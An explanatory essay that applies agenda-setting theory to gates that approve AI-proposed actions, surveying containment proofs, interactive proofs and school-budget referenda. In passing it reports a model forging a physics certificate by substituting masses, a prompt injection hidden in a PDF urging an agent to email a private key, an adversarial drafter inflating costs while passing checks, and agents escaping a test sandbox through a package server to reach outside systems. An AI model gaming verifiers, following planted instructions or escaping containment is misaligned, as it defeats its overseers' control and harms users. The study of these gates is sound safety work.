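# Can a proposer with no power to approve still steer the gatekeeper?

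## Proposers, gatekeepers and the claim that capability stops mattering

Many institutions divide a decision between a party that proposes and a party that approves. A legislature sends a bill to a president, who signs or vetoes it. A prosecutor picks the charges, and a jury convicts or acquits. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) gives both examples and a third, in which a search committee puts forward a candidate and the organisation decides whether to hire. Suppose a university department has such a committee, and the director can only appoint the committee's candidate or leave the post empty. The committee cannot appoint anybody, but does the director control who gets the job?

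Political scientists and economists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly as agenda setting. Software engineers now face it too, because AI systems propose actions (a payment, a change to a database) that some other component has to approve. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, report a broad consensus that a model should not authorise its own actions and that ordinary deterministic code outside the model should make the final decision. Manchuliantsau (2026), in *From Checker to Forecaster*, traces the idea to earlier control systems, in which a trusted safety mechanism can overrule a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, and notes that those designs suit cases where a check is possible at the moment of decision. Some engineers go further and argue that the proposer's capability makes no difference to safety if the gate is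 well built. If they are right, an institution could safely take proposals from a party that it neither trusts nor understands.

### The rules of the game

The *proposer* chooses what to submit, how to describe it and what evidence to attach. The description may include *framing*, which presents or interprets the submission without adding facts. The *gatekeeper*, which may be a person, a committee or a program, can only accept or reject the submission, not amend it or propose an alternative. The submission takes effect if the gatekeeper accepts it; otherwise the *default* stays in place. Political scientists also call the default the status quo or the reversion point.

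*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) gives the classic model of this game, in which a bureau or school board writes a spending proposal and residents vote it up or down. The law generally sets the default that applies if the proposal fails, such as zero spending or last year's budget, and the bureau cannot change it. The bureau knows the voters' preferences, and the voters know what they are voting on. Other versions relax these assumptions and get different results. *The Setter Model* (Rosenthal, 2012) lists what an analyst has to specify before predicting anything, namely each side's preferences, the rules, the information available, and whether the approvers look ahead or judge each vote on its own. Much of the disagreement about proposal power comes from different assumptions about these factors.

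Real approval procedures are seldom as simple as the model. In England and Wales, a panel recommends one name for each senior judicial vacancy to the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts. Cross, a member of the Judicial Appointments Commission, writes in *Appointment on merit* that the commission recommends but does not appoint. According to the official notes to the *Constitutional Reform Act 2005*, the minister can accept the name, reject it and require a different one, or require the selectors to reconsider. Ekins and Gee (2021), in *Reforming the Lord Chancellor's Role in Senior Judicial Appointments*, point out that the minister may reject once and ask for reconsideration once, and must then accept a name the panel has supplied. The minister therefore has no lasting default. Between 2005 and 2021, no Lord Chancellor rejected a senior recommendation outright, and only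 one asked a panel to reconsider.

That one was Jack Straw, who tells the story in a foreword to the same pamphlet. Straw thought the panel's choice for head of the Family Division was not up to the job and asked it to reconsider. Somebody leaked the dispute to *The Times* shortly before a general election, the panel sent back the same name, and Straw gave way. This is one minister's recollection, and the pamphlet argues for giving ministers more say. Still, it plausibly shows how a formal power to refuse becomes much less useful when refusing would be politically damaging.

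### Floor, capability and influence

The *acceptance set* is the set of submissions the gatekeeper would accept. In the department example, suppose the director would rather appoint any of six applicants than leave the post empty, and would refuse everyone else. Those six are the acceptance set. The director's *floor*, the worst result she can end up with whatever the committee does, is the empty post, since she prefers all six applicants to it.

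The floor drops if she can read only CVs and one of the six has invented a degree. Her gate then checks the CV, but she cares about the person, and this difference is a *specification gap*. Bhatia and Neuman find the same gap in gates for AI agents. Code can determine whether an action stays under budget and calls only permitted tools, but they argue that no check can determine whether the action does what the user wanted, because intent has no formal definition.

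*Capability* covers how many options the proposer can find, how much it knows about the world and the gatekeeper, and how well it argues. *Influence* is how much the final outcome changes when the proposer's goal changes and the gatekeeper stays the same.

A proposer can get its way without having any influence. If a committee wants a theorist and gets one, but the director would have refused everybody except that theorist, the committee was lucky. *Power and luck* (2012) sets out the political philosopher Brian Barry's contrast between luck, the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness, how much that probability rises if you do try. To measure influence, one has to put in a committee that wants an experimentalist, keep the same director, and see whether somebody else gets the job. In judicial appointments, a near-perfect acceptance rate is equally consistent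 with panels that imposed their choices on ministers and panels that chose whomever the minister would have chosen anyway. Straw's case is more informative than the other appointments because the two sides disagreed.

In *Influence in Weighted Committees*, Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019) use the swap to measure influence in voting bodies. They change one member's ranking of the options at random, hold everyone else's fixed, and compute how often the result changes. The rescaled score runs from 0, for a member whose preferences never matter, to 1, for a dictator. In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2025) define an agent's *menu* as the set of results that come about as that agent's preferences vary and everyone else's stay fixed. Their theorems cover only mechanisms in which honest reporting is always the best strategy, so they do not carry over directly to a game of proposals,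 but the definition of a menu does.

Write *A* for the acceptance set, *F* for the submissions that the proposer is able to find, and *d* for the default. A proposer who knows what the gatekeeper will accept has the menu

(*A* ∩ *F*) ∪ {*d*}

In words, this is everything that the proposer can find and the gatekeeper would accept, plus the default, which the proposer can always get by submitting something the gatekeeper will reject. A committee that has found two of the six acceptable applicants can bring about three results, and one that has found all six can bring about seven. The floor is the same in both cases because it depends only on *A* and *d*, so the proposer's influence can grow, up to the limit that *A* sets, without changing the floor. But if the proposer argues well enough to change which submissions the gatekeeper accepts, *A* is no longer fixed, and the floor may move too.

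### A policy on a line

Applicants have no natural order, so it is hard to say how far a proposer has moved the outcome. This is easier to measure when the policy is a single number, such as the size of a budget in some convenient unit. Suppose the default is 0, the gatekeeper's ideal is 0.3 and the proposer's ideal is 1, and each side prefers policies closer to its own ideal. Kartik and colleagues put the default and the proposer at the same points but leave the gatekeeper's ideal as a variable. In Romer and Rosenthal's version, the proposer wants the largest budget it can get.

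The gatekeeper would accept 0.3, its favourite, and reject 1, which is 0.7 from its ideal when the default is only 0.3 away. So the proposer cannot have everything it wants, and the gatekeeper does no worse than the default, provided that it can see the number it is voting on and keeps to its preferences. Agenda-setting theory shows how far above 0.3 the proposer can go, which depends heavily on where the default lies.

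### Three questions about a gate

Arguments about gates often slide between three questions.

*Can any submission make the gate break its rule?* On the line, this would mean that the gatekeeper accepts a policy it likes less than 0. A gatekeeper that is a program, or *verifier*, is *sound* if it never accepts a submission that breaks its stated rule. Engineers can sometimes prove that a verifier is sound, but the proof covers only the rule as stated. In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, Vyas and Stoev (2026) had a language model propose answers and a deterministic physics engine certify them. One task fixed the masses of two orbiting bodies and asked for confirmation of an incorrect value for a quantity computed from those masses. When the interface let the model supply the masses, the model obtained a certificate in 10 of 15 trials on tasks of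 this kind by substituting masses for which the value was correct. The engine's physics was correct, but it had certified the wrong system. Vyas and Stoev then made the masses read-only and had the engine derive the quantity itself, and they saw no forged certificate in 80 adversarial trials of that design.

*Where in the acceptance set does the outcome land?* A budget of 0.3 and a budget that the gatekeeper barely prefers to nothing both respect the rule, but they are very different results for the gatekeeper. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, separate this question from rule-breaking with unusual care. They study dataspaces, networks in which firms exchange data under contracts that software enforces. In their design, an AI agent drafts a policy, a human approves it, and the publishing software refuses anything without the human's approval. They prove that the agent's own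 actions cannot change the published policy. They add that the proof covers only authorisation, not what the agent may lead an honest approver to publish, and they call the guarantee the system's "smaller half". With no filter, 75 of the 90 edits they tested changed what an agreement permitted or required. That figure measures how much a drafter could alter if the approver accepted everything, not how often approvers would do so.

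A more capable proposer may still move the landing point, even when the gatekeeper's checks are proven sound. Vyas and Stoev report that capability determined whether their system reached a verdict, but did not affect whether a verdict could be wrong. If that holds generally, greater capability does not help a proposer break the rule, but it may help a great deal in choosing among the designs that pass. On the line, with the same rule and floor, a proposer that does not know the gatekeeper's ideal may play safe and ask for little, while one that has worked out the ideal can ask for exactly as much as the gatekeeper will accept.

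### Two meanings of "fixed"

The claim about capability concerns a fixed gatekeeper, and "fixed" can mean two things, one a strength and the other a weakness.

A gatekeeper may be fixed because it has made a *commitment*, meaning it has bound itself in advance to a policy, such as which submissions to accept. Suppose the director announces that she will appoint only one of her two favourites among the six. If the committee believes her, and prefers either of the two to an empty post, it will name one of them. But the committee knows that once it has named her fifth choice, she would rather accept than leave the post empty, so it has little reason to believe her. Romer and Rosenthal's voters are in the same position as the director. They cannot hold out for the budget they like best, because no rival proposal is coming and they each vote for any proposal they prefer to the default. Straw held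 out for one round. A program, by contrast, will keep applying its rule however much a rejection harms its owner.

A gatekeeper may also be fixed in that it cannot adapt to the proposer's motives. It treats a submission as if it had turned up by chance, when in fact the proposer searched for one that would pass. A program that always applies the same rule will usually have this defect too, unless its designer foresaw the motive and wrote the rule to account for it.

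Bayes's rule makes the cost visible. It gives the probability that a gatekeeper ought to hold after seeing evidence (the *posterior*) in terms of the probability it held before (the *prior*). For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*,

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

Suppose the director expects 40 of every 100 applicants like the one in front of her to be excellent, so her prior is 40%. A referee picked at random would write a glowing letter for three in four of the excellent applicants and one in four of the rest. That makes 30 excellent applicants and 15 others with glowing letters, so after reading one, her posterior is 30/45, or 67%. This is enough for her to appoint the applicant if her threshold is 60%.

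Now suppose the committee asks three referees, who judge independently, and passes on only the best letter. About 39 of the 40 excellent applicants will have a glowing letter, but so will about 35 of the other 60. The probability that an applicant with a glowing letter is excellent is now 39/74, or 53%, so the director should refuse, even though the letter itself is unchanged. She will make this correction if she knows how the committee works. If she takes each letter at face value, she will stay at 67% and make the appointment.

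### The positions

Engineers make the boldest case for the gate. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove that no action an AI emits through one small agent framework can have an effect outside the stated policy, whatever the AI's capability or strategy. Their guarantee excludes properties such as truthfulness. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (2026) likewise derives safety "for any proposal source".

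Agenda-setting theorists hold that a proposer who chooses the only option the gatekeeper considers has most of the power, since the gatekeeper can only compare that option with the default. Information design theorists add that a proposer who chooses which evidence to produce can steer even a gatekeeper who applies Bayes's rule correctly.

There are two arguments that a gatekeeper can resist the proposer's influence. The first is that a gatekeeper who knows the proposer's motives can discount its *cheap talk*, meaning statements that it can make without penalty and that nobody can check. The second is that a gatekeeper can regain control by choosing its own rules well and committing to them.

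The gates people actually build and use raise further doubts. An imperfect check may weaken as the proposer searches harder for submissions that exploit its errors. Many small approvals may add up to an outcome that the gatekeeper would have refused as a whole. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) prove that if the range of possible policies is rich enough, a proposer who can keep making new offers to a group of voters gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial default, even when the voters look ahead. Human approvers may also respond to framing and persuasion, which the model of a rational gatekeeper leaves out.

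## The case that a sound gate makes the proposer's capability irrelevant

### A check on every access

Engineers who hold this view take it from computer security, where a gate has to work against people who are trying to defeat it. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, and it commissioned a panel to work out how. The panel, whose conclusions appear in Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that any user might be hostile and could write and run any program. Existing systems could not stop such a user because their designers had guarded only against accidents. Every known team that had tried to break into one had succeeded. Anderson added that a failed attempt would have proved little, because the result depended so much on the team's skill.

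The panel recommended a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check lapsed whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. One could treat the whole operating system as the monitor, but it had at least 200,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

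The requirements apply only to the monitor. A more skilled user can write a cleverer program, but the program still has to request the file, and the monitor still checks that request against the list.

### Proofs that are hard to find and easy to check

Some questions, such as whether a program will ever overwrite another program's memory, are too hard for a gatekeeper to settle by looking at a list. The gatekeeper can then require the proposer to supply a proof, since many proofs are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a proposer might claim that 8,051 is not prime. Finding its factors by hand takes a while, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the claim with one multiplication. A more capable proposer can factor much larger numbers, but it will never find factors of 8,053, which is prime. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares such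 evidence to a receipt because it is quick to check, even if the search for it may never end.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, based a plan for controlling very capable AI on this asymmetry. They argued that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood, and that cheap, reliable hardware can check proofs. People could therefore rely on an AI's proof without knowing its motives. The plan started from *proof-carrying code*, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it will obey a stated rule, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running it. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to extend this to physical machines, so that a DNA synthesiser or a drone would not operate without a valid proof of safety. People would keep control of the rules, with help from AI. In 2023 the hard steps were writing the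 code and the proof, which Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to take over soon.

### Containment verification

By 2026 language models could do this work on a small scale. Moon and Varshney used them to write the specification and proofs for PocketFlow, a small framework that carries out the actions an AI chooses. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, then checked the result. Their policy lets the AI read files only inside a designated workspace, call only the tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. They compare the design to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which fall under gravity if the operators lose control.

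Moon and Varshney's proof represents the AI as a procedure with no body that may return any action the interface can express, which they call a *havoc oracle*. They prove nothing about the AI itself. If the oracle requests a file outside the workspace, the framework must ensure that the request has no effect. Dafny accepts the proof only if the framework obeys the policy for every action the oracle could return.

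The argument uses two descriptions of the framework: a short abstract model of how it ought to behave and a detailed concrete model of how it operates. In either one, the framework is in some state *s*, receives an action *a*, emits an event *e* (perhaps one with no effect) and moves to a new state *s*′. The policy, Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′), is true if that step is permitted. Their Theorem 3.2 rests on two assumptions:

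- **Abstract safety.** Whatever sequence of actions arrives, every step of the abstract model satisfies its policy.
- **Refinement.** The two models start in corresponding states. Whenever they are in corresponding states and the concrete model takes a step, the abstract model can take a matching step on the same action, which leaves them in corresponding states again. If the abstract step satisfies its policy, the concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

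For PocketFlow, Dafny proves both. The rest is an induction. Take any AI, and let *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, … be the actions it issues. The models start in corresponding states. If they still correspond after *n* steps, refinement supplies an abstract step that matches the concrete model's response to *a*ₙ, so they correspond after *n* + 1 steps too. The whole concrete run therefore has an abstract counterpart that received exactly the same actions. By abstract safety, every step of the counterpart satisfies its policy, and refinement carries this back to the concrete run. The conclusion is that

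for every sequence *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, … and every step *i*, Π(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) is true.

The AI's capability is irrelevant because the theorem holds "for every sequence" of actions. An AI here is any rule that takes the history so far and returns the next action. A more capable AI may produce a different sequence, but the theorem still covers it. By contrast, a thousand test runs without a violation are evidence about the kinds of sequence that occurred in those runs, and a more capable AI might produce other kinds.

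*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) contains a shorter induction of the same type. The starting state is safe. From any safe state, the gate either blocks the next action, leaving the state unchanged, or allows it after a solver has shown that the next state will also be safe. Every state the system can reach is therefore safe.

The value of this kind of guarantee depends on the interface. Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow with only four types of action. They point out that the proof would guarantee very little if the interface included a general "run any command" action.

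### What happens after a rejection

Rejecting a submission protects the gate's owner only if what happens instead is safe. When an AI asks to read a forbidden file, the framework can do nothing, but a power system has to do something at every step. *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* addresses this case with tasks such as running a household battery and deciding which power stations to switch on. An AI drafts several steps ahead. A verifier simulates them in order and stops at the first one that would break a physical constraint. If even the first step fails, a trusted solver supplies an action instead, and the verifier checks that as well.

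According to Proposition 1 of the paper, every action the system applies is feasible, whatever the source of the drafts. The proof uses no facts about the drafter. The system applies a drafted action only if the verifier has admitted it. If the verifier admits none, the system applies the solver's action, and the solver is assumed always to have a feasible one.

The experiments support this argument. One language model with 12 billion parameters broke the constraints in 98% of episodes when its drafts went straight to the battery, and in none when they went through the gate. In a harsher test, an attacker with full knowledge of the verifier made a new plan at every step to cause a violation. It succeeded in every episode without the gate and in none with it. The system fell back on the solver each time, so the attacker only cancelled the time that drafting would have saved. An ordinary drafter's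 capability benefited the owner. On a large power-station problem, a model with 8 billion parameters made the system almost three times as fast, while costs rose by 2.1%.

Doing nothing always complies with a rule that forbids something, but it can break a rule that requires something. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate lets a payment through, it cannot make the confirmation arrive. If it blocks the payment, it may obstruct a proposer who was going to confirm. Ray proves that a gate that decides before each irreversible action and never interferes with compliant behaviour can enforce only prohibitions whose violation would show up after finitely many actions, such as a daily limit on transfers.

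### Claims too large for the gatekeeper to check alone

In all these designs, the gatekeeper can check each submission in full. An *interactive proof* extends the argument to claims that would take too much work to check in full. The proposer, called the prover, answers a series of questions that a much weaker verifier chooses partly at random.

In a standard illustration, a prover claims to a colour-blind verifier that two balls are different colours. The verifier hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, and its chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. A more intelligent prover would do no better, because it cannot see the coin.

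*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) formalizes this argument. A protocol has soundness error *δ* if the verifier accepts any false claim from any prover, even one with unlimited computing power, with probability at most *δ*. Repeating the protocol can make *δ* arbitrarily small.

Their paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the idea to AI oversight. Earlier work had mostly used debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two AIs of equal ability, one of which is truthful, and they look for protocols that work with a single untrusted prover. But many claims depend on human judgements or on a large database, which the verifier can consult only a few times. No protocol can handle every such claim, because when the result depends on every answer being correct, the verifier has to check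 them all.

Chen and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to special cases. The most natural is a *robust* computation, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. Suppose a result depends on 10,000 human judgements and would be the same even if up to 5% of them were wrong. The prover first commits to all 10,000 answers. The verifier then picks 90 at random and asks a person those questions. If more than 5% of the answers are false, the chance that all 90 checks miss them is below 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. Otherwise, the result is right anyway. The full protocols also have to establish that the prover asked the right questions and calculated correctly from the answers, and most of the mathematics deals with this.

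*Statistical* soundness holds against any prover, but some of these protocols have only *computational* soundness, which relies on cryptography and so holds only against provers with limited computing time. With computational soundness, capability is irrelevant only while the prover can't break the cryptography. In the 90-question example, a prover that could break the cryptography behind its commitment could change its answers after learning which ones the verifier meant to check. Protocols of this kind are still tempting in practice because they need fewer rounds and less work from the verifier.

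### The worst case depends only on the gate

The general statement behind these results is simple. Let *x* be whatever the proposer submits, *A* the acceptance set and *d* the default. Then

outcome = *x* if *x* is in *A*, and *d* if it is not.

Either way the outcome belongs to *A* ∪ {*d*}, and this is true however the proposer arrived at *x*. Now let *u* measure how good an outcome is for the gatekeeper. It follows that

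*u*(outcome) ≥ min { *u*(*d*), the lowest *u*(*a*) for any *a* in *A* }.

The right-hand side is the floor, and it contains no term for the proposer's goals, knowledge or skill. If the verifier is sound, everything in *A* obeys the stated rule. If the default also obeys the rule, so does every possible outcome.

All this assumes that the proposer cannot argue its way into a larger *A*, so people who hold this view want the gatekeeper to be a simple program. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes a design in which the AI picks from a finite list of action types and ordinary code answers "allow" or "deny". In one example, an attacker hides an instruction in a PDF telling the AI to email out the user's private key. Even if the hidden text fools the AI completely, the gate will still block the email because the key is labeled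 confidential. A second language model as the gatekeeper could not guarantee this, because it would read the same text and an attacker could write text that fools both. Bhattarai and Vu compare the hidden instruction with older attacks on databases, which engineers stopped by sending commands and data through separate channels rather than by filtering for suspicious words.

The inequality bounds the worst case, and a weak proposer may never get near it. If a loose rule lets one terrible submission into *A*, the bound is terrible, but it may take a very capable proposer to find that submission. Capability therefore affects how close the outcome comes to the bound, but not the bound itself. Defenders of the view can fairly answer that an owner who wants a guarantee should plan for the bound.

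### Conditions and exclusions

The people who prove these theorems are mostly careful about what they leave out. The most important condition is that every effect passes through the gate. Anderson required the monitor to run on every access, and assumed that other measures would identify users correctly and protect the building and the communication lines. Moon and Varshney exclude direct network access, operating system faults and hardware failures, and recommend additional barriers around the framework. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* also has to assume that an action has no side effects beyond those in the paper's model.

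Capability matters again here because a more capable AI is better at finding ways around a gate. Lee and Lee recount a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing AI agents in an environment without direct internet access. The agents could use a server that supplied software packages, and they used it to communicate with one another. They then combined previously unknown security flaws with exposed credentials to reach another company's live systems. The test ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and nobody had proved that the package server was the only way out. The incident is therefore not a counterexample to the theorems, but it suggests that their main premise is hardest to secure against the proposers for which people most want the guarantee.

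The theorems also don't cover properties of content. Moon and Varshney's policy can refer to the type of an action, its arguments and the state of the system, whereas truthfulness depends on what the AI's words mean. Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments. A program can enforce a spending limit by adding up the transfers. But enforcing a rule against emailing personal information to strangers requires judging whether a message contains any, and that judgment will sometimes be wrong.

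Bhattarai and Vu distinguish *authorisation security* (the system never performs an action its policy denies) from *overall safety* (nothing harmful happens). A user with permission to send emails can send a harmful one, and the gate will let it through. They claim only authorisation security for the gate, which they regard as one of several layers of protection.

A sound gate will also refuse some good submissions. Pérez-Acle considers a gate that must decide from a program's code whether the program will ever perform a forbidden action. A program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. A sound gate has to refuse it for now, although it may well be harmless. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound set of checkable rules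 will fail to certify some safe program. Such cases were rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, so a sound gate may refuse few safe programs in ordinary use. A capable proposer can reduce these refusals by finding proofs that a weaker one would miss.

### Which permitted outcome?

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorems don't determine which member of the acceptance set the gatekeeper gets. Moon and Varshney's framework lets an AI read any file in the workspace and call any approved tool, in any order, up to its step limit. An AI trying to help and one trying to waste its owner's money both satisfy the policy.

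*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* reports an experiment in which an attacker was trained against the system to find drafts that would pass the safety check and cost as much as possible. The attacker never caused a violation, but it raised costs above those of an ordinary forecasting program in the same role. A separate check on cost limited the increase. Proposition 1 holds for both cheap and expensive schedules, and the proposer had some influence over which were chosen.

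## The case that choosing the proposal is most of the power

Agenda-setting theorists answer the question that the containment theorems leave open. If the proposer knows what the gatekeeper will accept, the outcome is the acceptable option the proposer likes best.

In 1978, Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that a school board has no rival making competing proposals. They treated it as a monopolist protected by barriers to entry. Economists at the time usually explained public spending by competition between candidates, in which each candidate has to offer the budget that the median voter wants, or a rival could win by offering something closer to it.

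### Solving the example

On the line, the default is 0, the gatekeeper's ideal is 0.3 and the proposer's ideal is 1. The gatekeeper judges a policy *x* by its distance from 0.3, so it accepts whenever

|*x* − 0.3| ≤ |0 − 0.3|.

This is true of every policy from 0 to 0.6. The proposer wants the highest number it can get, so it submits 0.6. The gatekeeper accepts and ends up 0.3 from its ideal, exactly as far as if it had refused. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes. If the gatekeeper refused when indifferent, the proposer would ask for very slightly less.)

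The engineers' lower bound therefore holds, but here the gatekeeper normally gets only that minimum, because the proposer takes the whole gain from replacing the default.

More generally, let *g* be the gatekeeper's ideal, *p* the proposer's ideal and *d* the default, with *d* no higher than *g* and *g* below *p*. Then

outcome = min { 2*g* − *d*, *p* }.

The first term is the point as far above the gatekeeper's ideal as the default is below it. The second is a cap, since the proposer won't ask for more than it wants even if the gatekeeper would approve it. The factor of two depends on the gatekeeper disliking overspending and underspending equally. If it disliked overspending more, the proposer would have to ask for less, but could still go up to the point where the gatekeeper was indifferent between the proposal and the default.

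With the two ideals fixed at 0.3 and 1, the outcome changes with the default as follows:

| Default | Gatekeeper accepts | Outcome | Outcome's distance from gatekeeper's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 1 (capped) | 0.7 |
| −0.2 | −0.2 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 only | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 (nothing submitted) | 0.2 |

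### Why a worse default helps the proposer

The gatekeeper compares each submission only with the default, so it will accept a worse submission if the default gets worse. Lowering the default from 0.2 to −0.2 therefore doubles the outcome, from 0.4 to 0.8, even though neither side's preferences have changed.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to demolish an old bridge and build a new one. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the condition of the old one, if replacing it is worthwhile. But if the department makes a single offer to the voters, it can get a more expensive bridge approved when the old one is worse. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters will approve a new one so expensive that every one of them would have preferred something cheaper.

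The model also implies that a gatekeeper can gain by giving up some of its power to refuse. Suppose the law lets a board spend 0.2 without the voters' approval. The default rises from 0 to 0.2, and the outcome falls from 0.6 to 0.4, which the voters prefer. Romer and Rosenthal applied the same reasoning to zero-base budgeting, a reform then before the US Congress that would have made federal agencies justify their programmes from scratch every five years. They warned that the reform, which its supporters hoped would eliminate waste, might instead strengthen the agencies, at least for programmes that most members of Congress would be unwilling to lose.

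### What extra capability buys

Suppose the proposer can draft only two workable budgets, 0.25 and 0.5. Both would pass, so it submits the larger one. A more capable proposer that can draft any budget, and knows what will pass, submits 0.6. More drafting skill wouldn't help it, because the gatekeeper will refuse 0.61 whoever wrote it. The engineers are right that the gate limits what capability can achieve, but within that limit, the extra capability increased the policy's distance from the gatekeeper's ideal from 0.2 to 0.3.

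We can measure the proposer's influence by replacing it with proposers that want different budgets and comparing the results. A proposer whose ideal is 0.1 gets 0.1, and one that wants no budget gets 0. The fully capable proposer's menu is therefore the whole range from 0 to 0.6. For any default, the menu's width is twice the distance between the default and the gatekeeper's ideal. At a default of 0.3 the width is zero, so even the most capable proposer has no influence.

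The line leaves out quality, meaning improvements that both sides want. Suppose a skilled proposer can improve any policy, and both sides value the improvement as much as moving the policy 0.1 closer to their ideal. The gatekeeper will now accept anything up to 0.7, so the proposer submits 0.7. The gatekeeper is again no better off than under the default, because the proposer has used the improvement to get a policy it likes more. The gatekeeper keeps part of the benefit only if the improvement is worth more than 0.4, because the proposer can then get its ideal policy without using up the whole improvement.

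### The power to withhold

In the last row of the table, the gatekeeper would prefer 0.3 to the default of 0.5, but the proposer prefers 0.5 to anything lower, so it submits nothing. Similarly, a search committee that dislikes the director's favourite applicant can leave that person off its list, and the director then cannot appoint them.

According to *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, scholars of legislatures agree that committees are "gatekeepers" in their jurisdictions. The word there means that a committee can hold back a bill, so it describes the party that proposes rather than the one that approves.

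Kiewiet and McCubbins, in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, tested a consequence of this power on the annual spending bills that Congress sends to the US president. If a bill is late, Congress customarily funds the agency at a stopgap rate, which is either last year's rate or the lowest figure that either chamber has passed for the new year, whichever is less. The stopgap rate is usually below what either side wants. A president who wants to spend less than Congress can therefore threaten a veto, at least if the stopgap rate is closer to the president's ideal than the bill is. A president who wants to spend more can't use this threat, because a veto would reduce spending further.

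Kiewiet and McCubbins compared presidential requests with congressional decisions for 43 agencies and programmes after the Second World War. As they had predicted, a president's request affected the budget much more when the president wanted to spend less than Congress did, because a veto can restrain Congress but cannot make it offer more.

### Oregon's school budgets

Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test of their model in Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval to spend more than a statutory amount. This default was based on the district's 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. It varied widely between districts, did not depend on current budgets, and in many places was zero. If competition gives the median voter what he or she wants, the default should not affect spending, but if the board acts as a monopolist, districts with low defaults should spend more.

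*Asymmetric information and agenda control* (Filimon, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) found that defaults did matter. Adding them to a standard median-voter equation significantly improved its account of school spending, and the effect was strongest where the default was too low to keep the schools open. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) studied 111 districts in the 1971–72 school year, allowing for family income, the local cost of school taxes and the number of children per family. It estimated that a school needed about $211 per student to open, and that districts with defaults just below this threshold proposed budgets about 14% higher than districts just above it. The size of the effect is uncertain, as the standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 25%. The threat of closure was real, since some districts had closed their schools for months after failing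 to pass a budget.

The voting also suggests that boards were asking for nearly as much as they could get. A fully informed board that wants the largest possible budget should win by a bare majority, and the average yes vote on the first ballot was about 53%. Ladha and colleagues estimate that asking for $50 too much per student would have cut a board's expected yes vote from 53.5% to 44.6%. The average proposal was $957, so an error of about 5% would have been enough to lose.

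The boards' advantage came partly from voters' ignorance, which fits the simple model less well. Oregon gave districts an average of $229 per student in state aid, but people voted as if this money did not exist, so they thought rejecting a budget would do more damage than it would. Ladha and colleagues estimate that the overlooked aid raised proposals by about 30%, which is more than the effect of falling below the threshold. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks 1990) later extended the model to cases where only the proposer knows what will happen if the proposal fails, so voters have to infer this from the proposal.

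Second, above the threshold, a default 10% higher went with a proposal nearly 2% higher, whereas the simple model predicts a lower one. Romer and Rosenthal had shown in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) that a higher default could either raise or lower the proposal if boards were unsure who would vote. That uncertainty may explain the result, but allowing for it makes the model harder to refute. The Oregon data are much better evidence for the claim that a disastrous default helps the proposer than for the exact formula.

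Later work narrowed the finding. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied 544 districts in New York State. Large districts behaved roughly as if they wanted the biggest possible budget, while small ones proposed something closer to what the median voter wanted. The formula's cap allows for this, since a board whose ideal is 0.35 will ask for 0.35 even if it could get 0.6. A monopoly on proposals therefore does not by itself lead to high spending.

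Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied Oregon again, for the years 1981 to 1986. They too found that large districts relied on inadequate defaults, and the implied threat of closure, to get more than the median voter wanted. This is useful support because Romer and Rosenthal worked on all the other school-budget studies described here. However, Stevens and Mason also found that large districts used state aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar. In the 1971–72 data, the aid had increased spending without reducing local taxes, so voters' failure to notice it may not be a general feature of such elections.

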